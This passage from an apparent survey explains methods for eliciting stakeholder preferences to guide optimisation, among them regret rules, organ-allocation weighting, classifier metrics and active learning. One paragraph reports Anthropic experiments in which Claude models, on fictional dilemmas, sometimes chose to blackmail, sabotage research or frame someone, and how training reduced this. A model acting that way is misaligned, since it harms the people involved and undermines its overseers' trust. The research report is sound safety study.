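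The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller models on 3,960 answers from the 132 people in the earlier survey, then tested them on 1,320 other answers from the same people. Accuracy rose from 41–46% to 56–66%. Only the best of the four came close to a small neural network trained on the survey alone (67%). Before fine-tuning, the models never chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable, because the models had no information about whose answer they were predicting, and people disagree about when to flip.

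More recent models also assume preferences that a ranking leaves open. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose someone ranks four items in the order a, b, c, d. We can't tell from the ranking whether they would prefer a and d together to b and c together. On almost every such question, all four models chose the bundle with the top item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude to select that answer when the ranking did settle the question.

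These gaps come from missing information rather than conflicting values, but the risk for planners is similar. A score learned from a judge like this will make it look as if all the options can be ranked, because the judge supplied the missing rankings itself.

### Searching without a complete ranking

A search program can still optimise when a ranking is incomplete. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished a *best* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* option, which no other option beats. In a complete ranking these are the same. But if a resident can't rank policies A and C, and there are no others, both are maximal and neither is best. A finite set of options always contains at least one maximal option, provided that "better than" never forms a cycle. The program can therefore return a short list of maximal options instead of a single winner.

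Planners can do part of this search without weights, by discarding any option that another matches on every metric and beats on at least one. They would discard a policy that saves 60 lives and reaches 50% of remote calls, because A saves more lives and reaches as many calls. A, B and C all remain. If planners apply the same test to people's judgments instead of metrics, the exact wording matters. The philosopher Brian Hedden shows that when options can be on a par, replacing "at least as good for everyone else" with "not worse for everyone else" makes "better" cyclic, as when X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X.

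Comparing policies over a range of weights eliminates more of them than the first test does. A policy that saves 104 lives but reaches only 30% of remote calls passes the first test, since no other policy saves as many. But it scores 0.18 against A's 0.40 at w = 0.4, and 0.52 against 0.60 at w = 0.6. Both scores change linearly with w, so A scores higher at every weight in this range.

Planners have to use the same weight for both policies in each comparison. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed giving each option its own range of values and calling one option better only if its whole range lies above the other's. Chang (2005) argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that this rule violates basic principles of comparison. In the ambulance figures, A scores between 0.40 and 0.60 and A+ between 0.42 and 0.63. One difficulty is that these ranges overlap, so Gert's rule would not count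 A+ as better, although it saves one more life and is otherwise identical.

Treating every maximal option as acceptable is risky when decisions repeat. A health service could move from C to A, which it can't rank against C, and later from A to a version of C that saves only 79 lives, which it can't rank against A. It could defend each move separately, yet it would end up with a worse policy than the one it started with. Broome thinks people can avoid irrationality here if they disown their earlier choice. Chang thinks that committing to an option can create a new reason to keep it. A search program can avoid the problem more easily by moving only when the new option is better than the current one.

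Sometimes a hard choice is better resolved by adding an option than by ranking the existing ones. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to moral dilemmas that originally had only two options. People and models often chose the compromise, though seldom when one person was advising another about safety.

### Minimax regret

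The health service must eventually adopt one policy. *Minimax regret* is a rule for choosing one when the weight is uncertain. For each possible weight, a policy's regret is the difference between its score and the highest score any policy gets at that weight. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If the weight w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, each policy's regret is largest at one end of the range, so planners need to check only the two ends.

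| Policy | Score at w = 0.4 | Regret | Score at w = 0.6 | Regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Minimax regret selects B. It would do so even if B reached only 68% of remote calls, although no single weight would then put B first. B's worst regret would be 0.13, still below 0.20. Minimax regret can therefore select a compromise that a weighted sum would reject at any weight.

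But the rule ranks all the policies, so it restores the comparability that the resident denied. A and C tie with a worst regret of 0.20. If A+ replaces A, the worst regret is 0.18 for A+ and rises to 0.23 for C, so one extra life breaks the tie. The rule therefore treats A and C as equally good, which the small-improvement argument was meant to show they are not.

Minimax regret also assumes that a shortfall of 0.20 is equally serious at every weight. At w = 0.4, A would have to save 10 more lives a year to match C, while at w = 0.6, C would have to save only 6.7 more to match A. A therefore has the larger worst regret in lives, but C has the larger one in coverage, because C would need 20 more percentage points at w = 0.6 and A would need 13.3 at w = 0.4. B has the smallest worst regret on either measure, at 2 lives or 6 points, so the choice of B doesn't depend on this assumption, although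 the tie between A and C does.

The choice can also depend on policies that nobody adopts. Suppose someone proposes policy E, which saves 110 lives and reaches 36% of remote calls. On the original scale, the worst regrets become 0.20 for A, 0.21 for E, 0.22 for B and 0.36 for C. The rule now picks A instead of B, although the resident has learned nothing new about either.

How serious these objections are depends on why the resident could not rank the policies. If one weight is correct and nobody knows which, regret measures what the service could lose by guessing wrong, and it is sensible to limit that loss. If "better" is vague, B falls short of the best policy under some acceptable precise meanings of the word, but never by more than 0.06, while A and C can each fall short by 0.20. But if A and C are on a par, there is no correct weight to discover and no hidden loss to limit. Officials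 who choose B then add their own preference for compromise. They may have good reasons for it, but they can't claim that the residents ranked B first. They could instead show residents the three maximal policies and ask them to choose.

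## What to ask stakeholders

The health service could consult residents in other ways than showing them three finished policies. It could describe two emergencies and ask which should get the only free ambulance. It could ask how much more important saving lives is than reaching remote homes. It could also ask residents to write down what a fair service would do, or have a dozen of them discuss it until they agree. A resident's answers may point to different policies depending on the question, so whoever chooses the question has some influence over the result.

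### Ends and means

Surveys about organ allocation commonly ask about individual decisions, as in the kidney studies, where people chose between two patients. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that this confuses means with ends. Choosing which patient gets an organ is a means to system-wide ends, such as how many people survive a year on the waiting list. They think stakeholders should judge those ends, and a computer should search for the allocation rule that best achieves them.

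The difference matters because the effects of a rule are hard to see in a single case. Suppose someone on the edge of town has sprained an ankle. The village ambulance could get there in 8 minutes and the town ambulance in 10. A resident who considers only this call will probably send the nearer one. But a service that always sends the nearest vehicle will sometimes leave the village with none, and a villager who has a heart attack then waits 25 minutes instead of 5. To weigh that risk, the resident would have to know how often such calls overlap. A table of each dispatch rule's yearly results already includes the effects of those overlaps.

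Zilberstein and colleagues showed people tables of this kind for heart transplants. Each question compared two imaginary allocation systems on six metrics: years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, the transplant rates for patients from poor areas and for those who are biologically hard to match, and the distance hearts travel. In one example, the second system had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but gave 55 fewer transplants to patients from poor areas. People could choose either system or answer "too close to call".

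Such questions are demanding. The 26 people who finished, all from academic communities, answered an average of about 40, and one answered 74. Those who gave up stopped after about eight, so the results come from people patient enough to work through dozens of tables. The approach also assumes that the simulator is accurate and that the six metrics cover everything that matters. But because the answers are not tied to any existing policy, they stay useful when the supply of hearts or the available treatments change.

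Planners can also ask about complete policies, describing both the rule and its expected results so that people can object to either. But someone must first design and simulate each policy, and knowing which of three policies people prefer gives little guidance in a search through thousands of others.

### Importance without amounts

The US organ system has used a different approach. Since March 2023 it has allocated lungs by a score that adds up points for attributes of each patient, such as medical urgency and distance from the donor, and it has been developing similar scores for other organs. To get advice on how to weight the attributes, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules, used the *analytic hierarchy process*, which Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s. Participants compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is than the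 other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) describes the kidney exercise, which had eight attributes and therefore 28 pairs.

The method treats the ratings as ratios. Suppose someone rates urgency 3 against being a child, being a child 2 against living nearby, and urgency 9 against living nearby. The last rating should have been 6, because 3 × 2 = 6. One common way to find compromise weights is to multiply each attribute's ratings together, counting 1 for the attribute against itself and using the reciprocal where it is the less important of the pair, and then take the cube root (because there are three attributes):

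- Urgency: 1 × 3 × 9 = 27, which gives 3.00
- Being a child: 1/3 × 1 × 2 = 0.67, which gives 0.87
- Living nearby: 1/9 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.056, which gives 0.38

Dividing each by the total of 4.26 gives weights of about 70.5%, 20.5% and 9%.

These questions are quick to answer, but they leave out amounts. As with the weight on lives in the ambulance example, nobody can sensibly say how much distance matters without knowing the range, such as whether the organ has to cross a city or a continent. Four days after the kidney exercise opened, its organisers reworded "a very nearby candidate" to make clear that the other candidate was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. Anyone who had already answered may have been imagining a shorter trip.

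Participants also have to guess at the consequences of each choice. One person, asked to choose between a medically urgent kidney patient and one who was extremely hard to match, wondered whether this might be the second patient's only chance of a transplant, but couldn't tell from the question.

In the heart exercise, urgency received 37.4% of the weight, good results after a transplant about 6%, and nearness about 3% (Messick, 2024, *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*). Members of the network's heart committee thought that nearness might need more weight to make allocation more efficient. That is a judgment about consequences, and the participants had no figures on which to base it. In the study of whole-system outcomes, by contrast, years of life gained received the largest weight. The participants and lists in the two studies differed too much to show how much of this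 contrast comes from the form of the question. But someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible can favour urgent patients in the mistaken belief that this does so.

### Views about the means

There is also a case for asking stakeholders about means. In the heart exercise, priority for children and for people who had once donated an organ together received 37.8% of the weight. Neither is among the six metrics in the study by Zilberstein and colleagues, so nobody in that study could express a view on them. Some of these views concern what patients have done rather than what allocation achieves. One participant in the kidney exercise called a past donor "most deserving of all on the waiting list", and another wanted to know whether a patient's own behaviour had made their case urgent.

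Planners can meet part of this objection by adding a metric, such as the share of past donors who receive a heart. This works less well for views about what a decision may take into account. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) cites a German committee's draft rules for automated vehicles, which forbid "any distinction based on personal features" such as age or gender. Two vehicle programs might injure the same number of people of each age every year, although only one used age to decide whom to avoid. The German rules would forbid that program and permit the other, even though their outcomes would be identical.

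Engineers can impose such a rule as a constraint, provided they know people want it. Zilberstein and colleagues are right that people shouldn't have to work out the long-run effects of a rule in their heads. But if planners ask only about outcomes, they can't find out which ways of reaching those outcomes people would reject. Planners could ask about individual cases to find these limits, then use tables of outcomes to settle the trade-offs within them.

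### Choosing between classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as patients with and without cancer. It can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, and a doctor may be unable to say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) describes a method for inferring that number from the doctor's choices, called *metric elicitation*. The doctor compares two classifiers by their error rates and says which is better.

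Suppose that, out of 100 patients, the first classifier detects 33 cancers with 10 false alarms and the second detects 30 with 4. A doctor who prefers the first accepts six more false alarms to find three more cancers, so for this doctor a missed cancer is at least as bad as two false alarms. If the doctor then refuses 24 extra false alarms for three more cancers, a missed cancer is no worse than eight false alarms. The next question can test whether it is worse than four. If we put weight w on a missed cancer and 1 − w on a false alarm, the first two answers put w between 2/3 and 8/9. If each answer halves the range of w, five answers shrink its width from 1 to about 0.03, provided the doctor makes no mistakes.

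*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) reports a small test of this procedure. Ten people compared charts of cancer classifiers until the program had estimated the weights they gave to missed cancers and false alarms. They then answered 15 more questions to check the estimates. For nine of the ten, the estimated weights predicted at least 13 of the 15 answers, and for three of them all 15. The weights differed widely between people. One person's answers implied that a missed cancer was as bad as about 1.8 false alarms, while two others' answers implied about 31. For six of the ten, the number was close to 6 or 7.

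Those predictions are hard to judge because the researchers had nothing to compare them with. All ten people cared more about missed cancers, so always picking the classifier that detects more cancers might also have predicted many of their answers.

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to fairness between groups. They assume that a person judges a classifier by the formula

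total cost = (1 − λ) × cost of errors + λ × cost of gaps between groups

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the gaps count. The questions come in three stages. People first compare classifiers that have the same error rates for every group, so that only the cost of errors can affect their choice. Comparisons in which the groups' error rates differ then reveal how bad each kind of gap is. The last stage finds λ. Suppose a person is indifferent between a classifier with an error cost of 10 and a gap cost of 8 and another with costs of 12 and 2. Then 10 − 2λ = 12 − 10λ, so λ is 0.25.

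This formula makes a gap of 10 percentage points exactly twice as bad as a gap of 5. The 2022 paper also allows squared gaps, which would make the larger gap four times as bad, but this requires more questions. Its test on people used only the simpler formula. Both versions assume that fairness depends only on the error rates of groups that the designers have listed. Someone who objects to a classifier because it uses patients' postcodes can't express this by comparing error rates.

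### Asking a group to agree

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) explained eight definitions of fairness to 18 people with no background in AI and asked them to choose definitions for a model that rated people's credit as good or bad. Each participant spent an hour alone with a researcher and an interactive display, then ranked their three favourite definitions.

Nobody put *demographic parity* first, although AI researchers use this definition most. It requires the model to give good ratings to the same share of every group. Seven people preferred to compare groups only among applicants who were alike in some relevant way, such as their employment. Six chose *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that an applicant's rating stay the same if only their age, gender or status as a foreign worker were different. This definition restricts how the model reaches a rating, so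 their choice is some evidence that people care about means.

The researchers then formed three teams, putting people with similar views on different teams, and gave each team an hour to agree unanimously on a definition. One team voted to narrow the list, split three to three over the last two definitions, and decided to use both. In another, everyone defended their own favourites and nobody changed their mind. That team tried a vote but would accept only a unanimous result, so it also combined definitions. The last team held a debate, in which two people did much of the talking, and combined two definitions.

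All three teams therefore reached agreement, but they had to be unanimous, and combining the two definitions was the easiest way to agree. Combining them also postpones the hardest question, which is what to do when a model can't satisfy both. The teams answered that only by ranking the definitions. Two teams put the comparison between groups first, and the third put counterfactual fairness first. If different teams drawn from the same 18 people could have chosen a different ranking, a planner who convenes a single team should be cautious about treating its conclusion as what stakeholders want.

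The discussions did help some people understand the definitions better, and a questionnaire doesn't let people hear each other's reasons. But eight of the 18 found the display mentally demanding, and each person spent two hours choosing definitions for one model. *Serious games for ethical preference elicitation* (Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game as a more engaging alternative to questionnaires and simple dilemmas.

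### Criteria written in words

Stakeholders can also state a criterion in ordinary language and leave somebody else to apply it. Awad and colleagues suggest deriving such statements from people's judgments of cases. In their example, a robot carer must decide whether to tell a doctor that a patient has refused medicine. The method gives each action a whole number for how well it satisfies each duty, such as preventing harm or respecting the patient's autonomy. A program then looks for thresholds that reproduce every judgment. The resulting principle might be to tell the doctor if the refusal would cause any harm, or if the patient would lose a substantial benefit and the loss of autonomy from telling the doctor is small. People can read this and object to it, which is harder with a list of weights. The method works only for cases where people agree on the answer.

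Language models can now apply much looser wording to thousands of cases. The model that stood in for a stakeholder in the generator study followed a written rule, and AI companies use longer texts to guide their models' general behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's guidance around five values, including minimising harm and respecting human intent. OpenAI wants its models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Writing the values down is not enough to make a model follow them. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a report in Chinese.

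Experiments at Anthropic, another AI company, show that a written text can make a large difference to a model's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. They trained a model on examples of good advice to people facing ethical problems. Claude drafted the advice, reread it next to the relevant part of its "constitution", a document describing how Anthropic wants it to behave, and then rewrote it to fit. After this training, the model misbehaved in about 1% of tests. A model trained without the rewriting step misbehaved in 19%.

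Training the model on examples that closely resembled the tests reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15% when the examples only showed good behaviour, and to about 3% when they also explained the reasons for it. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. If explanations also help models learn fairness, planners should collect people's reasons as well as their choices. The heart study gives some evidence against this, because language models that read participants' written explanations predicted their later choices no better than simple weights did.

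Blackmail is also an easy case, because almost everybody agrees that it is wrong. General wording is weakest on questions like fair allocation, which require trade-offs between things that everybody values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples in OpenAI's text have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The German vehicle committee also avoided a difficult trade-off. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, then added that programming a vehicle to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". A language model can apply these two sentences to any accident, but then the model, or the company that trained it, makes the trade-off. To check for this, planners can show stakeholders some of the model's decisions and ask whether they agree.

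### Who gets asked

All these methods need people to answer the questions. Hiranandani suggests asking doctors about medical classifiers, and perhaps groups of ethicists about fairness. Doctors know more than patients about the side effects of needless treatment, but patients are the ones who experience them. Awad and colleagues see problems with asking either experts or the public. Members of the public may be biased or poorly informed, and a majority may disregard a minority. But when every side of a dispute is defensible, a small group of experts may be reluctant to take a side, as the German committee was.

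The kidney exercise was open to anyone, but 65% of its 431 participants worked in transplant hospitals and only 10% were patients or recipients' families. Larkin therefore also gives results in which six groups count equally. Four of the six groups are professionals, so this correction only reduced professionals' share of the total weight from about 90% to 67%. If the organisers had treated all professionals as one group, their share would have fallen to 33%. The correction also gave a few members of the general public the same total weight as about 280 hospital staff.

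Such choices don't always change the result. In the heart exercise, patients, the public and three groups of professionals all ranked the seven attributes in the same order. Patients and hospital professionals both gave past donors a weight of 13.8%, although the committee had attributed the unexpectedly high weight to the large number of patients who took part. In the liver exercise, patients and caregivers had different priorities from hospital professionals. To find out whether groups differ, organisers have to ask enough people from each. Some people are hard to reach, such as those who need a heart but never get onto a waiting list, and those who will need one in ten years.

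The people who organise a consultation keep much of the power. The heart committee chose the attributes before the public compared them, and it decides the final weights. In the study by Zilberstein and colleagues, the researchers drew up the six metrics with clinical experts. This authority is more explicit in the AI companies' texts. Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026) explains that Claude's constitution puts Anthropic first, then the businesses that build on the model, then its users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a similar order at OpenAI, whose models should also consider the circumstances of other people affected, although those people have no say.

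A consultation cannot by itself settle who should take part, because someone must first decide whom to consult about that. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. Organisers can at least publish their reasons for including each group and show whether choosing different groups would have changed the result. They also have to choose people suited to the question, since some methods require much more of participants than others.

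| What people judge | What the method assumes | Costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individual decisions | Choices in single cases add up to the results people want | Easy to understand and good for finding exceptions, but hides long-run effects |
| Whole-system outcomes | The metrics are complete and the simulator is accurate | About 40 demanding questions each in the heart study; misses views about means |
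| Complete policies | Someone has already designed good ones | Planners must simulate each policy and ask again about new ones |
| Error rates of classifiers | Fairness depends only on errors and on gaps between listed groups | Few questions for two kinds of error, more for many groups |
| Importance of attributes | Everyone imagines the same amounts | Quick ratings, 28 for eight attributes, but the weights are hard to interpret |
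| Written principles | Whoever applies them fills the gaps as stakeholders would | Cheap to apply to many cases, but vague about hard trade-offs |
| Definitions, in group deliberation | Agreement reflects reasons, not pressure or fatigue | Two hours each in the study by Luo and colleagues, whose teams chose different priorities |

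## Learning a score from comparisons

Planners turn comparisons into a score by working out which weights would have produced the answers. For example, a resident might judge the three ambulance policies by a weighted sum, with weight w on lives saved and 1 − w on remote calls, and never make a mistake. If this resident prefers B to A, w must be below 6/11 (about 0.545). If the resident also prefers B to C, w must be above 4/9 (about 0.444), so the two answers together narrow w to a range about 0.1 wide.

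Asking about A and C narrows the range for w again, because those policies tie at w = 0.5. If the resident picks A, w lies between 0.5 and 0.545. Planners can then narrow the range further by asking about invented policies. Suppose one policy saves 10 more lives a year, the other reaches 22 percentage points more of the remote calls, and they are otherwise identical. On the rescaled metrics these advantages are 0.5 and 0.55, so the policies tie when 0.5w = 0.55(1 − w), or w is about 0.524. This is near the middle of the remaining range, so either answer removes about half of it.

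A question rules out no values of w if one policy is better on both metrics, because the resident will prefer that policy whatever w is. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) use such questions in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* to prove that planners who can't choose what to ask may never learn the weights, even from unlimited correct answers. Predicting the resident's answers to more questions of the same kind is much easier. A score can therefore predict almost every answer and still have the wrong weights, which becomes a problem when a search program applies it to policies unlike those in the questions.

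### Cutting away possible weights

Suppose the planners add cost as a third metric. The three weights must sum to 1, so each possible set of weights is a point in a triangle, and each corner gives all the weight to one metric. When a resident compares two policies, the weights that would make the policies tie form a straight line across the triangle. The resident's answer shows which side of the line their weights are on. If they give lives more weight than coverage, half the triangle is ruled out. If they also give coverage more weight than cost, only a sixth of the original triangle is left. With more metrics, the triangle becomes a shape in more dimensions, but each answer still rules out part of it.

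In the heart-transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues chose each question using the shape of the remaining region. Their program finds a central point in the region and the direction in which the region is longest. It then makes up two sets of results that differ along that direction and would tie if the central point were correct. Either answer cuts through the middle of the region, across its longest dimension.

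These cuts can stall when planners need high accuracy, so if the program has not finished after 30 questions, it switches to a different method. It lists millions of possible results, has the person rank a small sample of them through further comparisons, and removes every result that the ranking shows can't be the best. In simulations with six metrics and exact answers, 250 random questions did not determine the weights to the required accuracy. The cutting method needed up to about 50 questions, and the combined method needed fewer.

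A mistaken answer can cause the program to permanently discard the region that contains the true weights. Ge and colleagues deal with this by repeating each question and using the majority answer. Zilberstein and colleagues keep weights that contradict an answer by only a small margin. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes an earlier method, by Bertsimas and O'Hair, that allows for a limited number of wrong answers without needing to identify them.

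### When answers vary

A more common approach is to model the mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that people choose the better option more reliably when it is better by more:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a person chooses A, s_A and s_B are the two scores, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as s_A rises further above s_B.

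At w = 0.5, policy B scores 0.55 and A scores 0.5. With this lead of 0.05, the resident chooses B about 51% of the time. If we multiply all the scores by 10, the lead becomes 0.5 and the resident chooses B about 62% of the time. If we multiply them by 100, the resident does so about 99% of the time. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so the multiplier describes how consistently the resident chooses the higher-scoring policy.

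Planners can't separate the size of a gap between scores from the amount of noise using the answers alone. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025) point this out for a similar model in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* and fix the noise at a standard level. If planners do this for several people, a careful resident and a careless one with the same values will end up with scores on different scales.

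Under this model, an answer makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. Suppose the multiplier is 10 and the resident has preferred B to A and B to C. If w were 0.5, the chance of getting both answers would be 0.62 × 0.62, or about 39%. If w were 0.7, the chance would be about 14%, because the resident would usually have chosen A over B. Planners generally use *maximum likelihood*, picking the weight that makes the actual answers most probable. In this case, that weight is about 0.48.

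Under the model, planners would also have to repeat a close question many times to get a reliable answer. If the resident chooses B over A 62% of the time, they would have to ask about 43 times to have a 95% chance that the majority answer is correct. Even that assumes the resident answers independently each time, whereas a real person would remember their earlier answers.

Noise can also help by showing how strong a preference is. If a resident chose B in 62 of 100 comparisons with A, the model implies a gap in score of ln(62/38), or about 0.49. Exact answers would have shown only that B is better. Ge and colleagues note that even a question in which one policy wins on every metric becomes useful, because the rate of mistakes shows how far ahead that policy is. But this extra information comes from the formula, so if the resident makes mistakes because of tiredness, the planners will take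 them as evidence of a weak preference. The same 62% could also come from 100 residents with firm and opposite views, so pooled answers need separate treatment.

Planners also have to assume something about what people are comparing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examined choices between short segments of behaviour. Researchers had usually assumed that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. In one of the paper's examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The speeding car has the higher total because nothing bad has happened to it yet, though most people would presumably prefer the other segment. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how far each segment departs from the best available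 decisions. This model predicted people's choices better, and the scores learned with it led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. One year's ambulance figures can mislead in the same way if the service achieved them by delaying the replacement of old vehicles.

People may also be unable to choose. Erarslan and colleagues add a threshold to their model, so that a person who perceives only a tiny gap between two options calls them equally good. When 10–20% of answers were "equally good", their method clearly outperformed existing ones. But it treats every such answer as a near-tie, and people can also be undecided because they are torn.

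Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from conflict by adding up the reasons for each option separately. If a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, both totals are low and the person is indifferent. If it will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers, both totals are high and the person is in conflict. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when the answers didn't show whether people were indifferent or in conflict.

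### Curved scores and uncertainty

A weighted sum gives each extra life the same value, however many lives the service already saves. A resident might instead care much more about raising remote coverage from 50% to 60% than from 90% to 100%. Planners often use a *Gaussian process* to learn a curved score like this. It begins with a huge range of possible curves and the assumption that similar policies usually have similar scores. Each answer the resident gives makes the curves that agree with it more probable. The process then gives a best estimate of every policy's score, with a margin of error that is larger for policies less similar to those the resident has compared.

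Either the planners choose what counts as similar, or the program estimates it as it fits the answers. In a standard version, each metric has a *length scale*, which is how much a policy must change on that metric before its score can change much. With a length scale of 0.5, the scores of two policies that differ by 0.1 on one metric have a correlation of 0.98, so either score can be predicted closely from the other. If the policies differ by 1, the correlation falls to 0.14 and the prediction is much less reliable.

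Two rules fitted the resident's answers but ranked policy D differently. Instead of following either rule, a Gaussian process can give D a middling score with a wide margin of error, so the planners know to ask about D before they adopt it. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) also shows how to build principles of rational choice into such models.

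The margin is only as reliable as the assumption about similarity. Suppose a resident thinks a policy becomes unacceptable once any village has to wait more than 30 minutes. Policies with longest waits of 29 and 31 minutes are almost identical as inputs to a smooth model, so it will probably give them nearly the same score and may report little uncertainty about either.

### Choosing the next question

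Computer scientists call a method *active learning* if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. A simple version asks about two options that nearly tie under the current best estimate. But if they nearly tie under every plausible score, the answer will be close to random and the planners will learn little from it.

A Bayesian version tracks how probable each score is and looks for questions where the plausible scores predict different answers. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and the multiplier is again 10. The resident will choose A over C about 98% of the time if w is 0.7, and C over A about 98% of the time if w is 0.3. The planners can't predict the answer, but once they have it they will be almost certain which weight is right. If they instead asked the resident to compare A with an identical copy of itself, the answer would be just as unpredictable, but they would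 learn nothing about w.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested both versions of active learning against random questions. They simulated the respondents, so they knew the true weights. In each test, 50 simulated people answered up to 50 questions comparing options with 3 to 15 features. The researchers then checked how many of 1,000 further answers the learned scores predicted. Both versions beat random questions every time when the simulated people had fixed weights, answered without error and used a weighted sum.

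Some departures from these ideal conditions did little harm. If people made mistakes mainly when two options were close, the Bayesian version still did better than asking questions at random. But if a person's weights varied from one question to the next, active learning usually gave no advantage unless the variation was small.

A lasting change of mind could be worse. In one test, people began by using every feature and later relied only on the one that mattered most to them, as someone might to save effort. With five features and a change after 10 answers, the Bayesian version overtook random questions within about 10 more answers. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both versions did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the test, because they were choosing new questions based on answers that no longer reflected the person's values.

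Active learning also lost its advantage when the planners assumed the wrong form of score. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to patients over 50 whatever their exact age, while the program fitted a weighted sum. In these cases, with few features, active learning was about as accurate as random questions or less accurate. It still helped when the mismatch was slight, for example when only a few pairs of features affected each other's importance.

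Random questions did very badly in the heart study's simulations, but the simulated people had fixed weights and used exactly the form of score that the program assumed. All 26 real participants answered questions that the program had chosen, so the study can't show whether random questions would have worked as well for them. A similar doubt has arisen in training language models on people's preferences. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) notes that simple methods can be "surprisingly competitive" when a model has already learned a lot from earlier training.

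Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring a person's first few answers or giving more weight to recent ones, but planners need to know beforehand that early answers are unreliable. Planners can also include some random questions to test the score. Zilberstein and colleagues ended each session with 10 of these.

The best question also depends on what the planners want to know. Erarslan and colleagues helped food scientists find good settings for a machine, so they chose comparisons that would reveal the most about the best setting and didn't need accurate scores for bad ones. The heart study needed weights that planners could reuse, so its questions had to determine every weight.

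### How many questions are necessary

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that any method that always learns a weighted sum of d metrics to within an error of ε must sometimes ask at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) questions, even if people answer perfectly.

The proof works by counting. If ε is 0.05, each weight has roughly 20 distinguishable values. With six metrics, five weights can vary freely and the sixth makes up the total, so there are about 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sets of weights. Each question has three possible answers: one option, the other, or a tie. Thirteen questions can produce only about 1.6 million series of answers, so some sets of weights would have to share a series. Fourteen questions can produce about 4.8 million. Halving the permitted error raises the number of questions from 14 to 17, and so does adding a seventh metric.

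These figures are rough because the proof leaves out constant factors, but they show that the number of questions grows slowly. Ge and colleagues give a method that comes close to the limit when answers are exact. People in the heart study needed about 40 questions on average.

Suppose planners don't assume a weighted sum, only that more of any metric is never worse, and they want the policy with the highest total score for two people. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, finding that policy takes an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of metrics.

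To see why, suppose that each policy in a group does equally well on exactly half of the metrics and gets zero on the rest. No policy in this group is at least as good as another on every metric, so the assumption that more is better doesn't restrict how they can be ranked. Each of two people could therefore accept any selection of them and reject the others. If each person gives 1 to a policy they accept and 0 to one they reject, the highest total for any policy is 2 if they accept a policy in common and at most 1 otherwise.

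Finding the best total therefore means checking whether two lists share an entry. Computer scientists have proved that, in the worst case, the two people must exchange a number of bits roughly proportional to the number of possible entries. There are 20 entries with six metrics, 184,756 with 20 metrics and about 138 billion with 40. One three-way answer carries at most about 1.6 bits, so the number of questions also grows exponentially with the number of metrics.

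This result shows that assuming "more is better" does not guarantee that a reasonable number of questions will be enough. The result is less discouraging for a small problem, because twenty possibilities are manageable. Real residents are also unlikely to accept and reject policies in such an arbitrary pattern, and the proof is about finding the exact best policy, when a health service might only need a good one.

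### Assuming the form of the score

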